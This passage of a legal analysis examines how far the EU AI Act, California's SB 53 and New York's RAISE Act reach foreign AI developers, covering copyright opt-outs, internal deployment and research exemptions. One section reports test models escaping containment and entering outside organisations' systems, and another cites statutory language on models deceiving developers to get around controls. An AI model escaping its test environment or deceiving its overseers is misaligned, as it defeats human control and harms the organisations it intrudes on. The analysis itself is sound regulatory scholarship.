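The first three steps concern copyright law alone, and they are hard to fault. Eleonora Rosati disputes them, arguing that copying is functionally essential to a model and that EU law may therefore govern the copying when the model is available in the EU. Her argument resembles the reasoning in Wood Pulp on foreign price-fixing. Quintais replies that copyright law has separate rules for copying and making available, and that a court cannot merge the two merely because one leads to the other. Even Malte Stieper and Michael Denga, whom he cites as supporters of a wide reading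 of the AI Act, accept that offering a model in a member state does not sufficiently connect the earlier foreign copying to that state.

The second step assumes that all the copying happened abroad. Peukert has suggested applying the copyright-policy duty when a developer collects pages from servers in the EU. In the blog post, Quintais largely accepted that a developer should have to respect EU copyright law if its web scraping has a clear connection to EU territory. The later policy brief casts more doubt on a test based on server location. Content delivery networks keep copies of the same page on servers around the world, so it may be impossible to tell which server a crawler used, and the Court of Justice has refused to base jurisdiction on a server in an uncertain place. This is a fair objection to the test as a general rule, but a developer still cannot be confident that all its copying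 happened abroad merely because its data centre was there.

The fourth step is the weakest. Giuseppe Abbamonte has called recital 106 a "market entry requirement", meaning that the AI Act makes respect for EU copyright standards a condition of selling models in the EU. EAPIL's *Which country's copyright law governs the training and development of generative AI* (2025) reports that a growing number of scholars see this as an answer to developers that move their training to countries with more favourable copyright laws. On this view, the territorial limits of copyright law do not stop the duty from covering training abroad, because the duty comes from the AI Act. The EU regularly refuses products that were lawful where they were made.

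Quintais finds it odd to penalise a company for not complying with EU copyright law when it obeyed the copyright law that applied to it. The objection has some merit. An unsafe toy is still unsafe when it arrives in Europe, but a user in Lyon may notice no difference between a model whose developer respected copyright opt-outs and one whose developer ignored them. However, the EU does regulate some goods by how foreign producers made them, as in its 2024 regulation on products of forced labour, so the oddity alone doesn't show that the AI Act leaves training abroad unregulated.

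In Article 53(1)(c), complying with "Union law on copyright" could mean obeying the law that already binds the developer, with its territorial limits, or following the standards in that law wherever the developer trains. The reference to opt-outs slightly favours the second reading. A newspaper in Lyon, for example, puts its opt-out on its website once, for crawlers everywhere, and the article requires a policy to "identify and comply with" such opt-outs without mentioning where the crawler is.

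### How much a recital can do

Recital 106 clearly supports the second meaning, but the Court of Justice has consistently held that recitals cannot directly create rights or duties. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) notes that the recital appears to give Article 53 an extraterritorial effect that the article itself doesn't mention. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* reads Article 53(1)(c) itself as applying wherever training takes place, but doesn't address this difficulty.

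Quintais is probably right about copyright law but wrong about the AI Act. If the article could only have the first meaning, he would be right that the recital adds a new rule and has no force. But the article seems ambiguous, so a court may use the recital to choose between its meanings. The purpose of the Act also counts against his reading, under which a developer that trained in Paris would have to respect opt-outs, while a competitor that did all its copying abroad could ignore them and sell to the same customers. Recital 106 is meant to remove this advantage. Still, the legislature could easily have put the crucial words in the article, and because it did not, the Commission runs a real risk of losing in court.

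A copyright owner whose work a developer copied abroad could not use the AI Act to claim damages for infringement, and could only complain to the AI Office. The Commission could fine the provider or take other action against it for breaching the Act. Under Recital 108, the AI Office monitors whether providers have met the duty but does not check the training data work by work.

It is also unclear how much the duty requires. Quintais points out that a "policy to comply" might mean full compliance, reasonable efforts or just a formal policy. If a formal policy is enough, the duty would be almost useless for a foreign-trained model, because the developer could write the policy the day before its European launch, which would have no effect on what it copied a year earlier.

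### The Code of Practice

Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that the AI Office helped to draw up. Articles 53 and 55 allow providers to rely on an approved code to show compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that does not follow the code or a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

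Under the Code's first draft, from November 2024, developers contracting for a dataset would first check whether its compilers had respected opt-outs. This addressed a gap in the Act, since organisations such as Common Crawl and LAION, which collect web pages or prepare datasets for others, are not model providers and have no duties under Article 53. Quintais welcomed the draft as "voluntary extraterritoriality", in which developers agree to follow EU standards abroad without anyone having to stretch copyright law. The third draft no longer mentioned recital 106, and he thought its measures could be read as either covering or excluding crawling outside the EU.

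The final Code, published in July 2025, commits signatories to using crawlers that follow robots.txt, and does not limit this to crawling in the EU. A signatory that trains abroad would therefore struggle to argue that its crawlers outside the EU may ignore opt-outs. How voluntary the commitment is depends on how readily the Commission accepts other ways of complying.

### What courts have said

No court has yet decided whether recital 106 binds a developer that trained abroad. The main European cases on AI and copyright are about copyright law itself, and the place of training has mattered differently from case to case.

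The place of training mattered most in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the High Court of England and Wales decided in November 2025. Getty, a photo agency, had sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim relied on a British rule against importing or dealing in infringing copies, which can cover an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have been an infringement. This is close to a market-placement rule within copyright law. The court accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a model, but rejected the claim because the model's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's images, so the model was not an infringing copy. Getty later received permission to appeal.

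A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court took a different view of what a model contains. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights society complained that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and repeated them to users. The court held that memorised lyrics in a model are a reproduction, that the text and data mining exception does not cover them, and that the chatbot's output also infringed copyright. The decision concerned the finished models and their output, so it did not depend on where OpenAI had trained them. In *AI in EU Law*, Hacker (2026) calls the two rulings divergent, although they concerned different models and evidence.

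The disagreement matters for models trained abroad. If a model contains no copies of the works, a developer that copied them lawfully abroad brings nothing infringing into Europe. If it does, supplying the weights in Europe may be a new act of copying or distribution there, and having trained the model abroad protects the developer much less.

The Court of Justice may soon give some guidance, though perhaps not on this question. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he recommends that the court refuse to answer the questions about training. He found no evidence that Google had trained on the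 publisher's articles, and he does not consider training an "online use", which is what the publisher's special right covers.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) nevertheless discusses training for completeness, including training outside the EU, but warns that his views on such hypothetical matters are sometimes only provisional. He concludes, however, that the exception for text and data mining generally covers training. If the court agrees, opt-outs will be the main limit on training with lawfully accessible works in the EU, and it will matter more whether the AI Act extends opt-outs to training elsewhere.

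Szpunar is firmer about the chatbot's answers. He considers that EU law can regulate them consistently with the principle of territoriality. An answer may infringe a publisher's rights if, for example, it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. A developer therefore can't escape EU copyright law altogether by training abroad, though the court has yet to give its judgment.

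### What the example company should have done

If the example company had wanted from the start to keep the option of entering the European market, its safest course would have been to begin with the data, before training. Its crawlers would have followed robots.txt and other machine-readable opt-outs, and it would have asked the suppliers of ready-made datasets how they had complied with opt-outs. It would also have recorded the date of each crawl and the opt-outs in place, because the law does not settle whether a copyright owner can opt out after a crawler has collected a work.

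The company would have notified the Commission within two weeks of deciding on a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its contract with the data centre in country B would have covered physical security and access to the electricity readings. The company would have had its security measures and risk assessment ready when the run began, or by the third day at the latest. The evaluations, the documentation, the public summary and the appointment of a representative in the Union could have waited until shortly before the first sale.

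If the company did none of this and now wants to sell in Lyon, it can still test the model and reconstruct most of the records. The copyright problem is harder to fix. The company could seek licences from the owners who had opted out, if it can identify them. It could retrain the model without their works, which would take another 87 days on a hundred thousand chips. Or it could sell the model as it is and prepare to defend Quintais's argument before the Court of Justice.

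## Does EU law cover a model that its foreign developer uses but does not sell?

Suppose the example company sells its model in Lyon and then trains a second, stronger model that only its own engineers use. They use it to write software, run experiments and help design a third. The company has duties under the AI Act for the first model, but it is much less clear that it has any for the second. A market-placement rule applies when a developer supplies a model, and the company has supplied the second one only to its own staff.

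Developers commonly use models that they do not sell. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The chapter also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. A company may also decide never to release a model.

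Developers use some of these models to build better ones. For example, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve has improved the efficiency of Google's data centres and of training the models it runs on. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so a rule that applies only after a sale could fail to cover a model while its developer is using that ability.

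California's law avoids the problem by expressly mentioning internal use. The AI Act does not, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds several ways the Act might cover such use, though important boundaries remain untested. Pistillo also considers the question open, but he leans towards reading the Act as covering internal use.

### Arguments for coverage

Pistillo's first argument for covering models that a developer uses but does not sell comes from the definition of "making available". Article 3(10) requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity", but it doesn't require the recipient to be outside the company. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's 2023 regulation on deforestation uses the same phrase and includes goods for use in a trader's own business. If the phrase is equally broad in the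 AI Act, the example company makes its second model available when it gives the model to employees in Europe for their work. The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support, because their examples of placing on the market include certain internal uses.

This reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words a long way, as Pistillo acknowledges. It also makes another of the Act's terms largely redundant. A provider "puts into service" an AI system when it supplies the system for first use to a deployer, or for its "own use in the Union". If placing on the market already included a company's own business use, the legislature would hardly have needed to mention own use separately. The two definitions also differ in wording, with one referring to use "in the Union" and the other to use "on the Union market".

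Pistillo finds a second argument more persuasive. To get useful work out of a model, a company has to connect it to software that supplies input and returns output, and often to tools, code and computers. The result is an AI system, and Article 2(1)(a) covers systems that a provider puts into service for its own use in the Union. Under Recital 97, the provider's model inside such a system counts as placed on the market, just as it does when a developer sells only a chatbot.

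If the legal fiction applies to systems that no outsider uses, the only internal models not covered are those the company hasn't built into a working system, such as newly trained weights. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* makes much the same argument.

The weak point is that the legal fiction appears in recital 97 rather than in an article. Pistillo relies on a Court of Justice ruling that a recital may help to interpret a rule. But recital 109 seems to exempt anyone who merely *uses* a model for scientific research, while Article 2(6) requires that the model was also developed for that purpose, and there Pistillo rejects the wider exemption because a recital cannot depart from the article. His two positions are consistent only if recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means without adding to it. That is easier to accept for a chatbot, where customers outside the company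 at least receive the model's answers.

The third argument is that a company would have duties for a narrow in-house tool and none for its most capable model if the Act covered internal AI systems but exempted general-purpose models and the systems built on them. Pistillo considers this a distortion that the legislature is unlikely to have wanted.

He mentions a reply in a footnote. Other commentators describe the duties for models as a "light" version of those for systems, so the legislature may have intended to ask less of model providers. Another option is to cover the system and leave out only the model. That would remove part of the distortion but do little about the most serious risks, because the Act's main duties for systems depend on what the system is for and are strictest for uses such as recruitment. Coding assistance is not normally one of those uses, even when it helps build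 the next frontier model.

### The wording against coverage

Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and putting into service covers a provider's own use. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo tentatively suggests that the legislature may have seen no need to repeat "putting into service" for models, because recital 97 already treats a model as placed on the market when it is inside a system that is put into service. That may be so, but the legislature could easily have repeated the phrase if it wanted this result.

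Three provisions on research also stand in the way:

- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service.
- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that someone has "specifically developed" for scientific research and development, and has put into service for that "sole purpose".
- Article 3(63), the definition of a general-purpose model, has its own exception for models used for research before their placement on the market.

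Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as excluding work on a model from the Act, but not use of the model. The exclusion applies while the example company trains its second model and checks how well it performs. It ends when engineers start using the model to write the company's software, because the model is then in service. On this reading, Article 2(8) is consistent with Article 2(1) because it describes the period before the Act starts to apply.

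It can be hard to tell when that period ends. According to Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Pistillo, the company gave a growing number of staff access to several snapshots of the model during late-stage training for "provisional internal use and evaluation". Those employees were testing and using the model at the same time. It is also unclear whether Article 2(8) covers all the usual stages of development, from planning to safety training, or only some.

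Article 3(63) is harder to answer in this way, because its exception is for models *used for* research, and the example company's engineers use theirs for research. Recital 97 narrows the exception to models whose *sole* purpose before placement is research, development or prototyping, so a model that also reviews contracts would fall outside it. A model used only for AI research would still fit, unless the legal fiction treats building it into an internal system as placing it on the market. If the fiction applies, the research comes after placement and the exception is irrelevant; otherwise, the exception confirms that the model was never covered.

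### Purely internal processes

Recital 97 also provides that the duties for models should not apply if a provider uses its own model only for internal processes that are "not essential" to any product or service it offers to others and that do not affect people's rights.

The European Commission states the converse in its FAQ. The duties do apply to a model that a provider uses for internal processes essential to a product or service for third parties, or for processes that affect people's rights in the Union. The carve-out is meant to relieve developers, but it is also good evidence for coverage, since there would be no reason to exempt harmless internal uses if the Act covered no internal use at all. (It is still only evidence from a recital.)

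Some cases are fairly easy to decide. If the example company uses its second model to rank applicants for a job in Paris, the model affects their rights. If the model checks every customer's request for signs of misuse before the first model answers, it is probably essential to the service. If it only summarises the minutes of staff meetings, the carve-out applies.

The use that worries people most, helping to develop the next model, is a harder case. The company could argue that it can go on serving its customer in Lyon whether or not the research succeeds. The Commission could reply that the third model will also be a product, and that the second model was essential to making it. The company has the stronger argument as long as the second model only speeds up the research, as AlphaEvolve did when it made Google's training more efficient. "Essential" suggests that the product could not exist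 without the process. The Commission's argument gets stronger as models take over more of the research, but a regulator would need to know a good deal about the company's research to tell when the second model had become essential.

### Scientific and product-oriented research

The research exemption in Article 2(6) could matter a lot, because a developer might describe everything it does with an unreleased model as science. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, with the words "specifically" and "sole" excluding a general-purpose model that the company also uses for its legal or personnel work. Under recital 25, a system used for research but not covered by the exemption remains subject to the Act. The recital deals separately with "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting system or model goes on the market or into service.

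Whether Article 2(6) exempts a system that a company builds only to automate AI research depends on the meaning of "scientific", which the Act does not define. Pistillo borrows a definition from REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research is done to develop a product or substance further, and may take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. Pistillo takes two criteria from these definitions, the scale of the research and its purpose.

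Applied to AI, these criteria would exempt a "model organism", which is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, so that they can study it in the laboratory. They would also exempt a small model that a company trains only to learn how such models compute their answers. But they would not exempt research into using chips more efficiently or fixing weaknesses in current products. The law would therefore cover a system that the example company builds to help make its next commercial model.

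Scale doesn't carry over well as a criterion for whether AI development is scientific research. As Pistillo concedes, the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and nobody doubts that it is for science. The GDPR doesn't use scale either. One of its recitals says scientific research should be interpreted broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. That interpretation would cover much of what an AI company does. Purpose is a better criterion, but it can be hard to apply because a discovery about how models learn may be published as science and then become the basis of the next product.

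In practice, whether science is a system's "sole" purpose may decide more cases than whether its purpose is "scientific". A company that intends to sell whatever its research system helps it invent will have trouble showing that science was the system's only purpose. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so if a company built a system purely for science around a general-purpose model, the exemption could cover the system but not the model.

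### If the staff and servers are all outside the Union

Most of these arguments depend on somebody using the model in Europe. Now suppose the example company's second model runs in country B and everyone who uses it works in country A.

The location of the servers probably makes little difference. If a company engineer in Dublin used the second model through a coding assistant running in country B, the use would take place in the Union in the ordinary sense. Pistillo gives access for staff in European offices as an example of a provider's own use in the Union. Article 2(1)(b), which covers deployers established or located in the Union, could also apply. If only the servers were in the Union and all the users were elsewhere, the answer would be less certain because the Act does not explain what "in the Union" means here.

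If the engineer in Dublin loses access, neither route applies. The company no longer puts a system into service in the Union, so the legal fiction in recital 97 has nothing to apply to, and no employee in the Union uses a system either.

The remaining basis is Article 2(1)(c), which covers AI systems whose output is used in the Union. Pistillo applies it to a developer that runs a research system abroad and sends the results to European staff, who use them in their work. Because the provision covers systems and not models, it would not by itself impose the duties for models with systemic risk. A court would surely hesitate to extend it to software written by the internal model, on the theory that customers in Lyon use the model's "output" whenever they use the company's product. Recital 12 does count content as output, but this reading would also cover any foreign company that sold software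 in Europe after using AI to write it.

The Commission's test of essential internal processes might still apply. Under its FAQ, only effects on the rights of people in the Union count, but the FAQ does not specify where the process or the third parties must be. If the second model checks requests from Lyon for misuse, the Commission has a decent case that the Act covers the model, even though the checking happens in country B. If the model only helps with research in country A, its only connection to Europe is that the company sells something else there. On the more natural reading, the Act then doesn't cover it.

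This would let a company without European researchers avoid the Act without changing anything. A company with a laboratory in Paris could avoid it only by keeping its best tools from the people there. That might be expensive, and it would be an odd result for a law that is also meant to encourage European research.

### The information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

These questions arose in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had entered the computer systems of outside organisations. According to officials quoted by Euronext, both companies had informed the Commission before announcing the incidents publicly, and the Commission was considering a more formal follow-up.

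By 7 September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), which called this the first regulatory move under the Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, later said the requests covered evaluation by outsiders, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of.

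The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic also concerned the incidents themselves. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission wrote to both companies in October to ask for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected EU-based organisations. The companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient. According to the European Commission, the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

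The Commission has explained its legal position in two rather different ways. In September it told MLex that internal use of a model, such as this testing, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident individually. In October an unnamed official gave another explanation to Luca Bertuzzi, who wrote Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the official as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

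The first explanation depends on how the company uses the model internally and would apply even if nothing went wrong, while the second depends on what the model does outside the company. The official believes the Hugging Face incident qualifies. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, operates worldwide, and Euronews reported that the incident had affected customers in the EU.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. He thought lawmakers never envisaged such escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, told MLex that nobody should read the Act as leaving a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating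 in the real world.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to say how it interprets the testing exemption. He told MLex that assessing incidents one by one does not give enough legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption proved too broad. The Commission has received other requests for guidance on the Act's research exemptions, but the ones highlighted on its Interoperable Europe portal concern pre-clinical research and medical products.

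On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings. If it opens proceedings, which can end in a fine, the companies will be able to see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings under procedural rules in force since 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces those rules.

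### Duties for which model?

According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the Act requires companies to assess risk for particular models, so the Commission would have to show for which model a company had breached its duties.

The question is simpler for a model already on the EU market. Its provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout the model's life, and Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption therefore doesn't cover a badly contained test of a model that its provider already sells in Europe.

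Faegre Drinker, a law firm, describes the OpenAI incident as involving two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. MLex describes the models as unreleased. The difference matters because, if GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the Union at the time of the test, the Commission could open a case about that model without deciding whether EU law covers internal use. The Commission would still have to show that OpenAI had failed in its duties for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it could not do so merely by showing that something went wrong while another model did most of the work.

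This ground may also reach some unreleased models. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of a large pre-training run as part of the same model, so an unreleased version that shares its pre-training run with a marketed model would count as that model. The testing would then come after placement on the market, even though no customer had seen the new version. This reasoning would not cover a model from a separate pre-training run. The developer knows which run a model came from, and a regulator can find out with an information request.

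If the tested model is legally separate and not yet on the market, the Commission has to show that the Act covers that model itself. It could argue that the company was already using the model internally, in a system that it had put into service. But this argument shares the weaknesses of the legal fiction in recital 97, and it fits testing worse than other internal uses, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model is placed on the market. Evidence that employees in Europe had also been using the model for ordinary work would considerably strengthen the Commission's case.

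It could also argue that the escape itself placed the model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, which requires a commercial supply. A company that loses control of a model hasn't supplied it to anyone, and the organisation whose systems the model enters is not a customer. The comparison with a virus explains why the EU might want to regulate escapes, and the effects principle would probably allow it to pass such a law. But the legislature made the AI Act's rules for models depend on supply, so harmful effects in Europe are not enough on their own.

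Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but this exception does not solve the problem. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI *system* for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Although an escaped model is acting in the real world, an accidental escape hardly fits that definition. Even if the exemption did not apply, the Commission would still need to show that Article 2(1) covered the model.

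Some of this matters less if the developer later sells the tested model in Europe. Developers that sign the Code of Practice commit to assessing risks during development and to going ahead with developing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They also report to the AI Office on how they have used the model, including for developing other models. The AI Office can therefore ask about a model's internal history once the developer brings it to market, though an escape may already have caused harm by then.

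The Commission is thus in a better position against OpenAI and Anthropic than against a developer with nothing on sale in Europe. If such a developer's model escaped from a test in country B and broke into a hospital's computers in Lyon, the Commission could not rely on duties attached to a marketed model. It would have to persuade a court that the escape was itself a form of supply.

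## Which developers do the California and New York laws cover?

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026, covers any "frontier developer", meaning a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A developer can therefore have duties for a model that it has never supplied to anyone. New York later adopted this definition in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but added a clause requiring a link between the model and the state.

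### California's definitions

A frontier model is a foundation model (roughly what the AI Act calls a general-purpose model) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That threshold is ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring counts only a handful of models above the threshold so far and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

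The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so a developer can't stay under the threshold by training in stages. If it trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP makes the result a frontier model.

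The laws are less clear about what happens when a different firm does the later training. If the operations from the original run count toward that firm's total, anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model, however slightly, becomes a frontier developer. But the definition of a frontier developer requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, which suggests that a firm must use 10^26 operations of its own. This seems the better reading, but it can leave a model over the threshold with no frontier developer. For example, if one company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the total exceeds the threshold but neither company has used enough on its own.

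(The law also doesn't specify whether to count failed runs, or the computing that goes into generating artificial training data. For a developer near the threshold, that could decide the matter.)

A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. The revenue can come from any country and any business, so a laboratory that earns almost nothing is large if a supermarket chain with enough revenue controls it. SB 53 doesn't define control, so a big investor with a minority stake and special voting rights may or may not count as an affiliate.

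A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. The example company's hundred thousand chips would pass 10^26 FLOP on the 29th day, but the company would be a frontier developer from the first day. The law is slightly flawed in its drafting, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which isn't yet true of the company's model on day ten. The sensible reading is that the intended total counts, since otherwise nobody could "initiate" the training of a frontier model.

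### No mention of conduct in California

These definitions do not refer to an office, a data centre or a user in California. Read literally, SB 53 covers a company that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in country B, sells it only in country A and has never dealt with a Californian. That company would have to tell its risk staff in country A about their rights under California's whistleblower rules, either with a notice in each workplace or in writing once a year.

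A court would probably look for some limit, because courts often presume that a legislature means to regulate at home, and the US Constitution restricts how far a state can regulate conduct elsewhere. But the text gives no basis for choosing among the possible links to California, which include an office, training, users and harm in the state. The Legislature has written such a limit before. According to the summary at the front of the bill, an existing California law on documenting training data applies to AI systems that developers make available "to Californians for use". The Legislature put no such phrase in SB 53.

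SB 53's definition of a developer does not depend on whether users can access its models. Crowell & Moring's reading is therefore narrower than the statute's text. They read the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. This is still a reasonable forecast of whom California will regulate.

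### When California's duties begin

Some duties apply from the start of training. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. It may not silence or punish employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers to the authorities. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

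"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

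A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and manages these risks. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights, so it applies before a model has any customers. The developer must review it at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

Other duties begin with deployment, which means letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Giving someone access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a few other basic facts. A large frontier developer must also summarize its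 risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The third party can be anywhere, so the example company's first customer in country A would trigger the report.

The report does not have to state training compute, although the whole law depends on it. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a foreign developer is covered. The California Legislature seems to have noticed the problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and one of its aims must be definitions that outsiders can verify.

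A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the Office in writing. The developer's framework must describe how it assesses these risks, and the developer must comply with its framework, so it could not easily avoid the duty by making no assessments. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally.

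SB 53 thus covers the example company's second model, which only its own engineers use, without a legal fiction. But its incident rules are narrow. Theft of weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. If an escaped model breaks into another company's computers and nobody is hurt, the developer must report it only if the damage amounts to harm from a catastrophic risk, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. So a developer might not have to tell California about an escape like those that prompted the European Commission's questions.

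### How New York's law changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes that the legislature would pass later. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

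The National Law Review reports that New York's December text determined which developers it covered using thresholds based on the cost of computing, and that the amendment replaced these with California's revenue test. The change probably makes the law easier to apply to foreign developers, because most companies already calculate their revenue. The cost of a training run depends on local prices, and a company that owns its chips and gets cheap electricity from its government has no obvious market price to report.

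The December text also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The final version leaves distilled models out of the definition of a frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A developer abroad that distils someone else's frontier model is therefore outside the law, even if the copy can do much of what the original can, unless the developer's own training passes 10^26 operations.

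The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the December version and replaced it with a new article. Its definitions of frontier model, frontier developer, large frontier developer and deployment match California's almost word for word, as do most of its duties. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred, which is less time than California allows. Unlike California, New York also lets its regulator veto a developer's alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries.

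New York added a definition of "person" that includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Companies that cooperate on a model could therefore count as one developer, which partly closes the gap for models that two companies train one after the other. The definition covers only nongovernmental organisations, so a foreign government's own laboratory appears to be outside the law.

### "Developed, deployed, or operating" in New York

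The biggest difference from California's law is section 1425 of New York's RAISE Act, which limits the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState notes that California's law has no such provision, and that the provision could help the RAISE Act survive a constitutional challenge. Section 1425 combines a training-location rule with a market-placement rule, and a model needs to meet only one of its three conditions.

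*Developed* clearly covers a training run in a Buffalo data centre. It may cover much less, because the Act doesn't define development and "in part" sets no minimum. A company that trains a model in country B but employs one engineer in Manhattan to work on it has arguably developed it partly in New York.

The Act defines *deployed* the same way California's law does, but the definition doesn't specify where deployment happens. When the example company opens an API account for a bank in New York, the bank is in the state but the servers are not. The most natural reading is that deployment happens where the customer is, since otherwise a developer could serve all of New York from a server in New Jersey without deploying anything in New York. However, the Act has nothing like the EU's guidance on targeting, so a developer with a worldwide website and no New York customers can't be sure whether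 it is deploying in the state.

*Operating* is the vaguest of the three terms. It presumably covers a model that runs on servers in New York, and perhaps also one that runs elsewhere while people in New York use it. It is probably the term that covers internal use by staff in a New York office. It could also apply to a developer that avoids deploying its model. Sending the model to a safety evaluator in Brooklyn isn't deployment, but the model may well be operating in the state once the evaluator runs it.

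The clause limits which of a developer's models the law covers. Suppose the example company sells its first model in New York and uses its second only in countries A and B. New York would require a framework, a transparency report and incident reports for the first model, but nothing for the second. Read literally, SB 53 would require the company to give California internal-use summaries for both.

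New York's regulator can make rules to implement the Act, and could use that power to explain what "operating" means. The university exemption has a geographical limit of its own. It covers academic research at accredited colleges and universities "in New York State", so a university in Toronto would not qualify. (Few universities anywhere could afford such a training run.)

### What developers must file with New York

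A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. According to the New York State Senate's text, the statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
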